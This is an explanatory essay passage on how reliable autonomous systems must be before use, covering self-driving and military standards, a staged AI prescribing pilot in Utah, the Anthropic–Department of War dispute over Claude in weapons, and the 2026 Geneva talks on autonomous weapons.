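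Blame ratings can't be converted into a decision threshold, because 44 points against 32 doesn't mean that a death caused by a machine is 1.4 times as bad. Choices between risks come closer to providing one. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which people preferred a vaccine that failed to work 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. To make that choice consistently, a person would have to count harm from the vaccine as more than 100 times as bad as a failure to protect. That is close to the ratio of 99 used earlier for a weapon that kills a harmless person. People probably don't calculate this way, but the preference suggests that many would want a machine meant to protect them to be very reluctant to do harm.

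### What existing standards ask for

Lawmakers and engineers have had to write standards for acceptable error that are more definite than survey answers. Three examples are Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the 2023 version of the US military's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and a proposal by Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, for certifying weapons.

| Standard | Error rate | Human comparison | Procedure |
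|---|---|---|---|
| British Act | None | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Government authorisation |
| US directive | None | None | Testing and senior review |
| Cummings's proposal | None | Significantly better than people in similar circumstances | Certification by testing |

The British Act requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles, with the aim of making them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than "safer than average" but harder to measure, since nobody knows the crash rate of sober drivers. The standard is more useful for judging particular incidents, which doesn't require a crash rate. For example, a careful driver who saw a woman crouching beside the car would wait.

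The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions and reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive sets no maximum probability of failure, so two panels of officials could both follow it and accept very different risks.

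Cummings set out the third standard in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), as an alternative to requiring "meaningful human control". Cummings argues that human control in the last seconds before an attack often means little. In 1994, for example, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

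Cummings proposes certifying two things separately. People would first decide that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon would then have to show, in objective tests, that it can identify and attack such targets with better odds than a person. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk missile already meets that standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but wrote that software relying on machine learning fell well short for targets that move or appear suddenly, and that engineers did not know how to test it for errors. AI has improved a great deal since, but there is still no published error rate for target recognition in the field.

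The school in Minab is a hard case for this scheme. The choice of target would have failed the first test, but the Tomahawk would have passed the second because it apparently flew where its planners had sent it. Cummings gives a similar example from 1999, when American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they had the wrong coordinates, killing three journalists. She accepts that people make such mistakes. Certification would at least make clear who was responsible. Cummings also wants to end American weapons makers' protection from liability, which would give them a reason to find errors before their customers do.

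Requiring a weapon to do better than humans means knowing how often humans make errors. If trained people attacked the wrong target once in 100 engagements, a weapon would have to complete about 300 representative trials without an error to show that it was no worse. If they did so once in 10,000 engagements, the weapon would need about 30,000 error-free trials. Nobody knows the real human rate, so a certifying body would have to test people as well.

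### Withdrawing the supervisor by stages

Regulators can also accept a machine provisionally and loosen supervision as it builds a record. Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review. An AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

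If all 500 cases turn out to be faultless, the testers could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the failure rate was below about 0.6%. The first 100 alone would only show that it was below about 3%. A system that made one serious mistake in 1,000 cases would have about a 61% chance of completing all 500 without one. A case counts as faultless if the physician finds no fault, so mistakes that the physician shares with the machine would not show up.

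Sampling is also a weak way to catch rare errors. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of them wrong, a physician who checked 50 would have a 5% chance of finding the wrong one, and would take about 20 weeks on average to find the first error. That delay is tolerable for a skin cream, especially if patients report a rash.

These clinical decisions test medical knowledge more than moral judgment. A second physician can usually say whether a prescription was suitable, most mistakes do little lasting damage, and patients choose to take part. The first stage could be used with a weapon if an operator approved each proposed attack and did not simply trust the software. The second stage would not work for a weapon, because a review after the attack cannot prevent a mistaken killing.

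### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, disagreed openly about whether a language model was ready for weapons. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the department. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved.

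Amodei did not object in principle to fully autonomous weapons. He accepted in the statement that they "may prove critical" to national defence, but argued that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and that the oversight and guardrails they need do not yet exist. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and wrote that it had not accepted.

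Amodei said the department would contract only with companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger, while the second implied its product was essential. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement and was asking to use the model for all lawful purposes.

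If both sides meant what they said, neither wanted Claude to run such a weapon at the time. They disagreed about who would decide when that should change. The department reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should make military decisions, and Amodei says much the same. But a supplier knows its product's weaknesses, and "lawful" is a loose limit because neither the law of war nor the directive sets a maximum error rate.

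Better accuracy could change Anthropic's position on weapons, although the company would still want oversight. Amodei gave no figure or test, so outsiders cannot tell how much more accurate the models would have to be. The department objects to a supplier's veto however accurate the model is.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

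About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened the final text and that its procedural objections had led to some formal sessions being cancelled. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations, Anews reports. The Geneva text therefore reflects what the most reluctant governments would accept and is weak evidence of what most governments want.

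The United States and Russia have long argued in these talks that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper, the United States added that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, for instance by making soldiers less likely to need to fire at once in self-defence. Unlike the first argument, this one depends on accuracy and would fail if the weapons proved worse than soldiers. Existing law does apply, but a state can accept that and still want a rule specifying what a weapon must be able to do before anyone uses it.

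The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Better engineering could make fewer weapons unpredictable. A low error rate alone would not make a weapon predictable, because a commander might know that it is right 99.9% of the time and still not know where or when it will strike. Limits on the area and length of the mission would reduce that uncertainty.

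Better technology would do less to weaken the case for the ban on targeting people. Greater accuracy would reduce the worry that machines will mistake civilians for combatants, but it would not answer the objection, as in Sparrow's argument from respect, that a machine should not select a human being to kill even when the target is lawful. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that target people, along with any that humans cannot meaningfully control.

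The UN human rights office warned before the conference that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could more easily obtain autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews. Greater accuracy could make this danger worse, because a weapon that reliably finds its intended target is safer for bystanders but also more attractive to a gang that wants to kill a judge or a journalist.
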